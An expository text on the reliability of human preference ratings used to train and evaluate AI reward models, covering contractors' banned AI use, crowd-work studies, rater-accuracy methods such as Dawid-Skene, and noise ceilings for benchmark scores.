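Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors on OpenAI projects have lost their jobs for letting AI do their work. He spoke to three contractors and obtained further documents. According to one document, OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the three said that people had lost work over AI use, and one said it happened all the time. A contractor who admitted using AI shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their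 work.

The ban also applies to reviewers, who check other contractors' work. They may not use AI to review or to write comments, and the rules count grammar and translation tools as AI. They may not use AI detectors either, because the instructions describe these as unreliable. Reviewers have to judge the overall pattern of someone's work themselves, so they can presumably miss AI use or suspect it wrongly.

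Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which supplies raters to AI companies. Mercor told 404 Media that it hires experts for their judgement, that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports that OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in the article.

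A fourth contractor, who has trained models for various AI companies, said they either "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly" or deliberately pick the worst answer, because they want to sabotage the models. The article does not link these choices to an OpenAI project.

These few anonymous accounts show that contractors use AI and give deliberately bad ratings, but not how often. The evidence for AI use is stronger, since several people described it and Mercor confirmed that it enforces a ban, while only one person described giving deliberately bad ratings.

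Even a full list of dismissals would not show how many contractors use AI. Suppose an employer with 10,000 contractors dismisses 300 for using AI. If reviewers catch half of those who use it and never accuse anyone wrongly, 600 contractors use AI, or 6%. If they catch only one in ten, 3,000 do, or 30%. If nobody uses AI but reviewers wrongly accuse 3% of contractors, the employer will also dismiss 300.

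Deliberately choosing the worst answer makes ratings less accurate than guessing does. Suppose careful raters pick the better of two answers 80% of the time. If one rater in ten guesses instead, the share of correct choices falls to 77%. If one in ten reads just as carefully but picks the answer they think is worse, it falls to 74%. In the noisy-choice model, a guesser has a b of zero and a saboteur has a negative b, which the usual version of the model does not allow. The fourth contractor doubted that their ratings made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too. That doubt is reasonable if several people rate each answer and can outvote a saboteur, but not if each answer has only one rater.

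### Measured rates of AI use

Researchers have measured AI use in other kinds of paid online work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West made an early estimate in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), for which they had Mechanical Turk workers summarise abstracts. Using keystroke records and a program designed to detect text written by language models, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Language models summarise quickly and well, and the researchers warned that the result might not apply to tasks for which models are less useful.

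*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), a follow-up on Prolific, gave similar results. In this study, 168 workers summarised scientific abstracts. The researchers used the program's judgements to estimate the rate of AI use in three ways, and got 33.3%, 35.2% and 35.4%. With margins of error, the estimates ranged from about 26% to 43%. As a check, the researchers also recorded whether workers had copied text. The program classified 55% of summaries as AI-written when the worker had, compared with 9% when the worker had not. This supports the estimates but doesn't confirm them, because people also copy text for innocent reasons.

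Both estimates date from the first year of ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion about how common AI-assisted work is, although they also found that employers routinely approve it. They surveyed 2,500 Prolific participants in July 2026 and asked 504 of them directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study.

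The other 1,996 took part in a list experiment, which lets people admit to something without revealing it. Participants see a list of statements and report only how many are true of them, so nobody can tell from an answer of "two" which statements were true. Only some participants' lists include the sensitive statement about AI. If those participants report an average of 2.1 true statements and the others report 1.9, about 20% of people have used AI.

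The greater privacy makes the estimate less precise, because answers to the other statements also vary. Sehgal and colleagues recovered some of the precision by using two lists for each participant. If the counts on each list have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error would still be about 6 percentage points. For the direct question, it would be about 3.5 points if 20% of participants said yes.

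Asking people whether they have ever used AI can also give a much higher figure than counting AI-assisted submissions. If 100 people each complete 50 studies and 20 of them use AI in one study each, 20% of people have used it but only 0.4% of submissions involved it. The question also covers studies that allowed AI, as Sehgal and colleagues point out, so a "yes" is not an admission of breaking the rules.

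Employers might ask people not to use AI. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested such a request, without enforcing it, in a five-minute survey on Prolific. Fifty people received the request and 50 were in the comparison group. With groups that small, even a fall in AI use from 30% to 15% would not quite be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

These studies mainly cover summaries, survey answers and other research tasks. None reports how often workers use chatbots when rating AI assistants, and that rate may be higher or lower. Choosing between two short answers is so quick that a worker gains little by consulting a chatbot. Reading two long answers and writing a critique takes much longer, so the temptation is greater. When a worker only clicks "A", there is no text to check for signs of chatbot use.

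### Why copied ratings are harder to correct than guesses

Hiring more raters can reduce the random error from workers who guess, but workers who copy the same language model's verdicts all repeat its mistakes.

In the table, careful raters and the language model each pick the better answer 75% of the time, and the careful raters choose independently of each other. The agreement figures give the average share of answers on which two raters from a group of five match.

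| Group | Agreement | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 63% | 90% | over 99% |
| Three in five guess | 51% | 69% | 85% |
| Three in five copy the same model | 74% | 75% | 75% |

The employer can tell from the low agreement in the group with guessers that something is wrong, and using a larger group makes up for much of the damage. The group with copied verdicts is right only when the model is, because the people who copy always form a majority and vote together. Yet this group looks the most reliable because it has the highest agreement of the three. Statistical methods that give more weight to raters who agree with others can make the problem worse.

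Real workers would share less error than this if they used different models or changed some of the verdicts, though similar models may still make similar mistakes, such as preferring longer answers. Workers who consult a model can be more accurate than those who hurry. If the model were right 95% of the time, workers who copied it would be more accurate than the careful raters in the table. However, the employer could then get the same ratings more cheaply by asking the model directly, and would know where they came from.

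Ratings copied from a language model are especially misleading as a test of a reward model, which is usually built from a language model too. Suppose the reward model and the model that workers consult are each right on 75% of pairs, and they make the same choice on 90%. If every worker copies the consulted model's choice, the reward model will appear to be 90% accurate. The test will count pairs on which both models are wrong as successes, and pairs on which only the reward model is right as errors.

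## Estimating which raters to trust

Statisticians have long estimated raters' accuracy without an answer key by comparing each rater's choices with other people's choices on the same pairs. They then give accurate raters more weight. Hundreds of ratings from one worker are much more informative than a single rating, which doesn't show whether the worker read both answers. Because these methods treat disagreement as error, they can discard careful ratings from a minority when people want different things.

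### The Dawid-Skene method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed their method for patient records, which contain observers' mistakes even when nobody knows the true value. The problem is circular. Finding the accurate raters requires the right answers, and finding the right answers requires knowing which raters are accurate. The method alternates between the two:

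1. Take the majority vote on each item as a first guess at the right answer.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing their ratings with the current guesses.
3. Recalculate how probable each answer is, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

To see how step 3 works, suppose A and B are equally likely to be the better answer before anyone votes. One rater, who is right 90% of the time, says A. Two others, who are each right 60% of the time, say B. The probability of these three votes is

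if A is better: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144

if B is better: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

The votes are four times as likely if A is better, so A has an 80% chance of being right even though the majority chose B.

In practice the method has to estimate the 90% and 60% accuracies, and starting from majority votes makes this slow. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". If these three people rate a very large number of pairs, the best rater agrees with the majority on 82% of them and the other two on 76% each. Those first estimates are too close together, and they give A only a 31% chance in the example. Over the next five rounds the figure rises to 41%, 45%, 48%, just under 50% and 51%, so the method first favors the accurate rater's choice on the sixth calculation. Estimating that rater's accuracy to within one percentage point takes more than a hundred rounds.

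Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020), in *SURF*, describe a simplified version that keeps only the most likely answer to each item and discards its probability. In this example, it would never move away from the majority vote, because B still looks more likely after the first round and so none of the guesses change.

The full method estimates a separate error rate for each kind of mistake. Jin and colleagues describe the result as a table for each worker, which gives the probability of each response for each true answer. This helps with consistently biased raters. Suppose a generous worker calls 95% of good replies "good", but also 60% of poor ones. A "good" from this worker raises the odds that the reply is good by a factor of only 1.6 (0.95/0.6), while a "poor" raises the odds that it is poor by a factor of 8 (0.4/0.05). Even a saboteur who picks the worse answer 80% of the time becomes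 useful, because the method counts that person's "B" as evidence for A, though this works only if most of the other raters are honest.

Estimating these tables takes a lot of data. With a five-point scale, each table has 20 separate numbers, so a worker who has rated 40 replies supplies an average of two ratings per number. Jin and colleagues call this the method's main drawback and review later versions that group workers with similar habits and use shared estimates for each group.

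Another extension, called GLAD, allows for some questions being harder than others. In simplified notation, the probability that a worker answers correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(−ability/difficulty))

GLAD has the same form as the noisy-choice model, with a worker's ability in place of b and a question's easiness in place of the gap in quality. Because each worker answers many questions and several workers answer each one, GLAD can distinguish disagreement caused by careless workers from disagreement caused by responses of similar quality. It can estimate ability and easiness only up to a common scale.

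### Raters who copy the same source

The calculation above multiplies 0.4 by 0.4 because it assumes that raters err independently once the true answer is fixed. Under this assumption, if A is better and one rater wrongly says B, the next rater is no more likely to say B than before.

Suppose instead that the two weaker raters copy every choice from the same website, which is right 60% of the time. They always agree, so they always form the majority, and the method estimates their accuracy at 100%. The careful rater agrees with them on 58% of pairs (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), so the method estimates that rater's accuracy at 58% instead of 90%. These estimates fit the votes perfectly, so further rounds don't change them. Collecting more ratings from the same three people would only make the wrong estimates look more certain.

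Lockhart and colleagues measured the effect of a milder kind of copying. In their simulation, a classifier labels images of handwritten digits and users correct its mistakes. Five users see each image, but some are too busy to respond. The system counts their silence as agreement, which has the same effect as copying the classifier's label.

| | Dawid-Skene, no busy users | Dawid-Skene, users busy 20% of the time | SURF, users busy 20% of the time |
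|---|---|---|---|
| Users and classifier each wrong 25% of the time | 100% | 96.6% | 99.5% |
| Users and classifier each wrong 75% of the time | 91.1% | 43.6% | 71% |

Each percentage is the share of images for which a method recovered the true digit. Dawid-Skene does surprisingly well with users who are wrong 75% of the time because each simulated user keeps making the same kinds of mistake. The method can learn to reverse these mistakes, but silent users disrupt that learning.

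SURF, the researchers' corrected version, treats the classifier as one more rater and estimates how often each user repeats its label. Someone who accepts labels that other evidence suggests are wrong is probably not checking them. But the correction can also make the results worse. With 15 error-prone users per image, a fairly accurate classifier and no busy users, SURF recovered 57.6% of the digits, compared with 100% for Dawid-Skene.

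An employer who suspects that workers are copying a chatbot could try the same approach by adding the chatbot's ratings to the data as another rater. The employer would have to guess which chatbot the workers use. The approach would also cast suspicion on careful workers who agree with the chatbot for good reasons, unless the data include enough pairs on which the chatbot is clearly wrong.

### Judging users by whether they prefer the stronger model

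Dawid-Skene needs several people to rate the same item. Services such as ChatGPT occasionally show a user two answers and ask which is better, but users ask their own questions, so usually only one person sees a particular pair, and the company can't insert gold questions. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to judge these unpaid raters. If one answer comes from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one, a user who reads them should pick the stronger model's answer more than half the time, while someone who clicks at random will pick it half the time.

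Their user model is

P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + h × (m − 1/2)

Here m is how often people who pay full attention prefer the stronger model's answer, averaged over the user's questions. The user's attentiveness is h, which ranges from 0 (choosing by coin toss) to 1 (full attention). The table shows how many times in 50 choices users should pick the stronger model.

| Attentiveness | Large gap between models (m = 0.8) | Small gap (m = 0.6) |
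|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 26 |
| 0 | 25 | 25 |

Chance alone typically moves these counts by three or four. Fifty choices are enough to tell an attentive user from a careless one when the gap is large, but the company would need far more when it is small. A procedure like the one in Dawid-Skene alternates between estimating how attentiveness varies across all users and estimating how attentive each person is. The company then discards the choices of the least attentive users and trains on the rest.

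Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who each made 30 to 50 choices. An attentive user picked whichever answer a particular reward model scored higher, and a careless one picked at random. The answers came from the 7-billion-parameter and half-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model. Cai and Li then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on either all the choices or only those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat those of the same model before training.

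| Source of questions | Simulated users | All users | Top 80% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 80% attentive, 20% mostly careless | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | attentiveness varies smoothly | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | 80% attentive, 20% mostly careless | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | attentiveness varies smoothly | 67% | 68% |

Filtering helped every time, though only slightly in the last case. A further test confirmed that the method depends on the gap between the models. When both answers came from the same model, so that m was 0.5, filtering left the win rate at 59%. Using the users' true attentiveness instead of an estimate raised it to 67%.

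The experiment used the same reward model to simulate the attentive users, determine m and choose the winning answers. It therefore shows that the method can find simulated users who choose at random, and that removing their choices brings the trained model closer to this reward model's standard. It can't show what would please real users. The researchers also gave the trained models two tests with fixed answers, one of general knowledge and one of school mathematics. Filtering raised the Qwen model's scores by 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points in general knowledge and 0.5 to 2.5 in mathematics, but lowered some of a different model's scores. These changes are too small and inconsistent to show whether filtering produces better models.

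### Careful users who prefer the weaker model

The method infers attention from agreement with the stronger model, so it needs to know how often that model's answers are better for each user (m). In Cai and Li's example, a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time may be fully attentive, with m = 0.6 for their questions, or mostly careless, with m = 1. Both explanations predict the same choices, so more choice data cannot separate them using this formula.

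For most of their analysis, Cai and Li assume that m is known and the same for everyone. They consider this a mild assumption when users ask about similar topics, and found that m varied little between three collections of questions. But the preferences in all three collections also came from the reward model, so the comparison shows that the model was consistent across topics but doesn't test whether different people would agree.

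Two kinds of user would mislead the method:

- Someone who wants brief answers reads everything carefully and picks the weaker model's shorter reply 55% of the time. If m is 0.8 for everyone, the best estimate of this person's attentiveness is zero.
- Someone else never reads the answers and clicks on the longer one. If the stronger model writes the longer answer 80% of the time, this person looks perfectly attentive.

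Filtering can then remove a group's preferences altogether. Suppose 280 of 400 users are careful and have common tastes, 40 are careful and prefer brief answers, and 80 are careless but still pick the stronger model 56% of the time. The company has enough choices from each user to rank the users correctly, and it drops the bottom 80. This removes all 40 users who prefer brief answers but only half of the careless users.

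Among other remedies, Cai and Li suggest that a company group users by background, such as mathematicians and biologists, and estimate m separately for each group. In a simulation with 5,000 users in two groups, the method recovered both values of m reasonably well. This works if the company knows which group each person belongs to, but people who prefer brief answers probably work in many professions.

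Another remedy is to use a reward model to estimate m for each user from the answers they saw. This may help when collecting training data, but it would undermine a test of that reward model, because the model would influence which users count as reliable, and those users' choices would then serve as its ground truth.

### Three roles for a rater

Whether to discard an unusual rating, such as one rater's objection to a reply that nine others found acceptable, depends on why the company asked for it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: they may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about something the designers don't know, or hold authority to decide what the assistant should do.

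If the raters' job is to apply the designers' judgement, the dissent matters only as a sign of what the designers would say. The designers can read the reply themselves and overrule the other nine raters if they agree with the dissenter, or retrain or stop hiring the dissenter if they don't. Coyne places OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early assistant, in this category. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were training the model on their own preferences, and they chose raters partly by whether they agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. The contractors who apply OpenAI's style rules in Project Lily seem to have the same role.

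When ratings are evidence about a fact, the weight of a dissenting rating depends on what the dissenter knows. Suppose a reply gives the dose of a drug, and a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time disagrees with nine laypeople who are each right 60% of the time. If all ten err independently, the laypeople have a 67% chance of being right. If the laypeople all rely on the same popular belief, they count as only one source, and the pharmacist has a 93% chance of being right. Dawid-Skene is designed for this kind of question, but it can't detect the shared belief, as it would need to here.

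Raters can also supply evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a joke offensive. In that case the one dissent is part of the answer, since it suggests that about 10% of people object, and removing it would wrongly lower the estimate to 0%. One objection among ten raters is still weak evidence, compatible with anything from under 1% to about 45% of the population objecting, so it makes sense to ask more people. The raters also need to be representative of the community, or unusually good at judging what it thinks.

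If raters hold authority, each rating is a vote. The majority can outvote a dissenter, but the company can't give the dissenter's vote less weight for disagreeing with the other raters or with the company. Coyne argues that a lone rater has no such authority. A group can have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the company agrees to be bound by their decisions. Crowd-workers choose their own tasks and work under the employer's instructions, so an ordinary rating job is unlikely to meet these conditions.

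Coyne gives raters different roles for different questions. The company may decide whether its assistant sounds excited or neutral, so raters can extend the company's judgement on that question. Questions about medication doses call for evidence about facts, and questions about offensiveness call for evidence about community standards. Coyne gives raters authority over political controversies, such as whether the assistant should say who won a disputed election, because the public has a claim to influence the decision even if the underlying fact is clear. "Helpfulness" combines several such questions, so Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings for each and handling them differently.

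The filter that Cai and Li propose conflicts with their definition of the right answer, which is the share of the whole population that prefers each reply. Under that definition, a user's choice is evidence about preferences, yet they identify careless users by how far their choices depart from the population's. Their model assumes that an attentive user answers each question like a random member of the public, so it doesn't account for a careful person whose tastes are consistently unusual.

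Coyne makes a philosophical argument and calls for experiments on how instructions affect raters. In practice, raters often can't tell which role they have. Coyne cites the instruction to make sure answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which one worker might read as a question about company policy and another as a question about their own values. If half the raters answer each question, some of their disagreement comes from the ambiguous instruction, and reweighting raters or having them vote won't fix that.

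Respecting disagreement doesn't require an employer to keep careless ratings, since attention checks and repeated questions can expose random clicking without penalising unusual tastes.

### Predicting how opinions vary

If disagreement among raters reflects real differences of opinion, a learned quality measure should predict it. For a joke, the measure would predict that 90% of people accept it and 10% object, or that ratings will average 4 with a wide spread, instead of just labelling it "acceptable".

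*Probabilistic Modeling for Crowdsourcing Partially-Subjective Ratings* (Nguyen, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) presents an early model of this kind. It uses features of the item to predict the average rating and the spread of ratings, and assesses each rater against that spread. The data were 24,132 ratings by 3,241 Mechanical Turk workers, who watched short videos of phone apps and rated from 1 to 5 how satisfied they would be with the phone's performance. The features included the app and the speed of the phone's processors. The researchers expected people to agree about very fast and very slow phones and to disagree about the ones in between.

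The model assumes that each rating is either sincere or careless. Sincere ratings come from the predicted range of opinion for that video, while careless ratings fall around 3 whatever the video shows. A rating far from the predicted average is therefore stronger evidence of carelessness when sincere ratings vary less. Suppose 80% of a worker's ratings are sincere, careless ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and the worker gives a 2 to a video with a predicted average of 4. If sincere ratings of that video have a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance that this one is sincere is under 1%. If the standard deviation is 1.2, the chance is 58%.

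Nguyen and colleagues compared their model with ordinary regression, which assumes the same spread of ratings for every item. Their model predicted the spread far better and the average slightly better. Nobody knew which of the real workers had been careless, so the researchers also simulated careless workers. They paid ten people to pretend to rate videos without watching them, and these people mostly avoided 1 and 5. The researchers then replaced most of the ratings from a tenth of the workers with these fake ratings. The main version of the model identified the simulated careless workers better than a simple rule that suspects anyone whose ratings are far from the average. A second version predicted the spread better but identified these workers less accurately, sometimes doing worse than the simple rule.

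The model describes opinion as a single peak around an average. If half of users give a blunt reply a 1 and half give it a 5, the average is 3, and the model would predict 3 as the most common rating even though nobody gave it. An assistant's answers also lack convenient features such as processor speed, so a measure would have to learn from the text which answers divide people.

If a measure predicts the spread of ratings without also modelling the raters, carelessness can look like real disagreement. Suppose everyone who reads two answers prefers A, but 60% of workers click at random. A will get 70% of the votes, the same share as if every worker read carefully and 30% preferred B. A measure that outputs 70% would accurately predict future votes from similar workers in both cases, but in the first case it would be wrong about what people want.

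Other methods keep track of who disagrees. Coyne discusses "jury learning", which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022. It models each rater separately, then lets the developer choose which groups should decide a question and in what proportions. Suppose the model predicts that 10% of one group and 60% of another would find a comment offensive. On a jury with nine members of the first group for each member of the second, 15% would be expected to find it offensive. On an evenly split jury, 35% would. If the assistant avoids comments that more than half of the jury find offensive, it will avoid this one only when the second group fills more than 80% of the seats.

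Gordon and colleagues found that a classifier of offensive comments scored lower once they properly counted the labels of people outside the majority. They concluded that no classifier can satisfy everyone, so the developer has to choose whose judgement to follow. A developer who averages all the ratings is also making that choice, in favour of whichever groups supplied the most ratings.

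## How rating errors limit the test of a reward model

In the opening example, the company's learned measure matched crowd-workers' choices on 657 of 900 pairs, or 73%. Whether that is a good score depends on how often the workers were right. Nobody has the correct answers, so researchers usually start by measuring how often raters agree with each other.

### Published agreement rates

While training InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who had passed a screening test, to compare answers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). These contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group who did not have to pass the test agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening does not guarantee higher agreement.

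The researchers also divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models matched 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for contractors in the training groups. The drop is small, so the models had mostly learned preferences that the contractors shared.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports lower agreement for Anthropic's data, about 63%, but between workers and Anthropic's researchers rather than among workers. The workers were right 63% of the time if the researchers were always right, or about 75% of the time if both groups made independent errors at the same rate. The comparison used only about 320 pairs, which Bai and colleagues suspect were unusually hard. They had selected workers for their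 writing, expecting good writers to be good judges, and had not checked the workers' choices against anyone else's.

Later projects screened raters more carefully, but agreement on ordinary comparisons stayed in a similar range. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, researchers recruited 16 Prolific workers with university degrees. Each had correctly judged at least nine out of ten pairs in which one answer was plainly better. On the real pairs, a worker's agreement with the other raters ranged from about 60% to 74%, depending on the type of task.

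*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 over more than 40,000 pairs, which seems to show far better agreement. Three to five raters judged each pair on a scale from "much better" to "much worse". The researchers then kept the three ratings that agreed most and removed pairs on which those three differed widely. They acknowledge that this filtering contributed to the high kappa.

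Filtering of this kind can produce agreement even when raters choose at random. If five raters toss coins to choose between A and B, at least three will make the same choice. Anyone who keeps only three matching ratings for every pair will find 100% agreement and a kappa of 1. The effect is weaker on a six-level scale, but readers still can't tell from the 0.89 how often two of the original raters would have agreed.

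*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives another example from the same data. It compares the final labels with the votes that produced them and finds 100% agreement wherever the label is not a tie. It treats that result as uninformative and instead tests whether some raters' votes predict the vote of a held-out rater.

### How benchmarks decide which answer is better

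Some reward-model benchmarks measure agreement with human preferences. Frick and colleagues, for example, used votes from a public comparison site. Other benchmarks get their labels differently, so a score of 80% may mean quite different things on different benchmarks.

RewardBench 2 checks answers differently depending on the type of question. A short program checks whether an answer follows a precise instruction. For factual questions, two language models judge each answer separately, and Malik and colleagues use the answer only if the two verdicts match. For mathematics, a majority vote among generated answers suggests the correct result, and a person then checks each item. The reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The best model in the 2025 paper scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions.

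Picking the correct answer from four is also harder than picking it from two. If a measure ranks the correct answer above each wrong answer 90% of the time, and these comparisons are independent, it will rank the correct answer above all three only 73% of the time.

RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two other benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used, also test correctness. For RM-Bench's chat questions, a language model writes a good answer, the designers insert errors into it, sometimes by changing a single word, and people confirm which version is right. JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The best conventional reward models trained on HelpSteer3 data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench. Models that write a critique before giving a score reached 85.5% and 78.6%, but needed more than a hundred times as much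 computing power.

Other benchmarks take their labels from language models. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which covers long research reports, the "better" report is the one that a language-model judge scored higher. The designers removed pairs with a gap of more than 10 points out of 100, which left the pairs where the judge's errors are most likely to change which report is labeled better. Three PhD-level annotators who ranked the reports agreed only 63% of the time at first, and about 85% after discussing their rankings. The 85% figure doesn't measure independent agreement because the annotators had conferred, as Google's contractors did when they met to settle their differences.

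*DeepResearch RewardBench* avoids the most direct kind of circularity by not testing the two main judges as reward models. However, a different language model with similar habits could still score higher by sharing the judges' mistakes. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) has the same difficulty. It rebuilt its preference pairs with verdicts from other language models, and 148 of the 156 test pairs kept the same "better" answer. The labels therefore depend little on the choice of judge, but lawyers might still disagree with all of the judges.

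### Deriving the noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is the highest score a perfect measure could expect when tested against imperfect ratings. To calculate it, suppose each rater picks the worse answer with probability e, independently of other raters and equally often on every pair. A measure with true accuracy a matches a rater when both are right or both are wrong, so

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

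A perfect measure has a = 1 and scores 1 − e. The employer can estimate e from agreement, because two raters also match when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If raters agree 73% of the time, e is about 0.16 and the ceiling is about 84%.

Two raters would also agree on 73% of pairs if they never made mistakes when one answer was better, but guessed on the 54% of pairs where the answers were too close to tell apart. They would agree on all of the other 46% and on half of the close pairs. A perfect measure would match a rater on the same share of pairs, so its ceiling is 73%.

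| | Independent errors on every pair | Guessing on 54% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 73% | 73% |
| Ceiling against one rater's choice | 84% | 73% |
| Ceiling against the majority of five | 97% | 73% |
| Five votes split 5–0 | 42% | 49% |
| Five votes split 4–1 | 40% | 17% |
| Five votes split 3–2 | 18% | 34% |

Extra votes correct independent errors, but taking the majority of five votes doesn't help when all five raters are guessing. A score of 73% for the company in the opening example could therefore mean that its measure is right on 84% of pairs, as often as a single rater, or that it is perfect.

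Most real data will fall between these extremes. If raters are interchangeable and judge each pair separately, the best possible score against one rater's choice lies between the agreement rate A and

0.5 + √((A − 0.5)/2)

If two raters agree on 73% of pairs (A = 0.73), a perfect reward model would match a single rater's choices between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on how the raters make errors. The InstructGPT reward models are hard to judge for the same reason. They matched new contractors' choices 69.6% of the time. With rater agreement of 72.6%, that would mean a true accuracy of about 79% if errors were independent. If the contractors were instead guessing on close pairs, the models picked the better answer in about 93% of the pairs that had one.

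*The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) reports a case in which more votes barely helped. Fifteen listeners compared each pair of clips from commercial text-to-speech systems. When the listeners were split at random into two halves, the majority votes of the two halves agreed only 53% of the time, just above the 50% expected by chance. On an older collection of recordings with more audible faults, they agreed 81% of the time.

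The same paper gives a ceiling of 76.4% for the commercial systems, but only for pairs on which listeners reached a clear majority. This excludes the evenly split pairs, which were the main problem, so a developer who reads only the ceiling would think the labels are better than they are.

A split vote can also come from people who read carefully and want different things. If 70% of users prefer the shorter answer, a measure can match a randomly chosen user at most 70% of the time, even though nobody has made an error. Coyne argues that agreement is the wrong check when raters are supposed to represent a varied public.

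Estimates of error rates in preference data vary widely. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real rates between 5% and 20%, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates rates close to 50% for some public datasets. The paper also finds that errors typically depend on the pair, with more disagreement on complicated or ambiguous requests. A single value of e is therefore only an average, and the ceiling will be lower than the simple formula suggests.

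### Comparing two measures

When errors are independent, an employer who knows e can reverse the formula:

true accuracy = (observed accuracy − e)/(1 − 2e)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a training method that corrects for wrong labels by dividing by the same 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate. At e = 0.5 the divisor is zero, because the labels carry no information about the correct ones.

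The factor 1 − 2e also shrinks the difference between two measures. If raters agree with each other 73% of the time, a measure that is right on 95% of pairs scores 80.5%, and one that is right on 85% scores 73.7%. The 10-point gap falls to less than 7 points. The better measure makes a third as many mistakes as the other, but this is hard to guess from the two scores.

A smaller difference takes more data to detect. Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, and the two measures' errors are independent.

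| Test | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| Perfect labels | about 140 |
| One vote per pair, both measures tested on the same pairs | about 310 |
| One vote per pair, each measure tested on different pairs | about 600 for each |

Testing both measures on the same pairs roughly halves the increase in data that the noise requires, because a wrong label then affects both scores equally when the measures made the same choice. The company still needs more than twice as many pairs as with perfect labels, and the number rises quickly as raters become less accurate. It would need about four times as many at e = 0.25 and about 25 times as many at e = 0.4.

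With a fixed budget for ratings, adding pairs is usually better than adding votes per pair. Collecting five votes per pair would reduce the number of pairs the company needs to about 160, but would raise the number of ratings from 310 to 800.

### Correlations and averaged ratings

Researchers often test satisfaction estimators by their correlation with numerical ratings. Random error lowers this correlation too, by an amount that the attenuation formula gives:

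observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the measure × reliability of the ratings)

Suppose an estimator has a true correlation of 0.80 with satisfaction and always gives the same conversation the same score, so its reliability is 1. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is only 0.57. The estimator would seem to account for 32% of the variation in satisfaction when it accounts for 64%. If the scores instead come from a language model and vary between runs, with a reliability of 0.9, the observed correlation falls to 0.54.

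Averaging several ratings makes them more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings when r is the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, four ratings have a reliability of 0.8, and the first estimator's observed correlation rises from 0.57 to 0.72. The highest possible correlation is the square root of the ratings' reliability, and the table shows it for different numbers of ratings.

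| Ratings averaged | Highest correlation if r = 0.5 | Highest correlation if r = 0.138 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

The single-rating reliability of 0.138 comes from *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), in which people rated how safe streets looked in photographs. With an average of 7.4 ratings per image, the ceiling on a model's expected correlation with the average ratings was 0.737. The model's correlation was 0.262, about 35% of the ceiling, so noisy ratings explain only part of its low score. By the Spearman-Brown formula, raising the reliability of the averages to 0.9 would take about 56 ratings per image.

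This formula counts shared errors as reliability. The street study similarly notes that its ceiling limits agreement with the people sampled, not with an ideal observer.

### Measures that agree with the crowd better than its members do

A measure can predict the average rating better than an individual rater does, and this need not be a fault, because individual raters make mistakes and a model trained on many people's choices can learn what they usually prefer. This may be why Anthropic's preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, even though the workers had supplied its training data.

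In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 Prolific workers rated 900 assistant responses, with about five ratings per response. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.58 against the workers' average, while individual workers scored 0.32 against the average of the others. *HumanAgencyBench* counts this in favour of using the model as a judge, although it doesn't treat the workers as ground truth.

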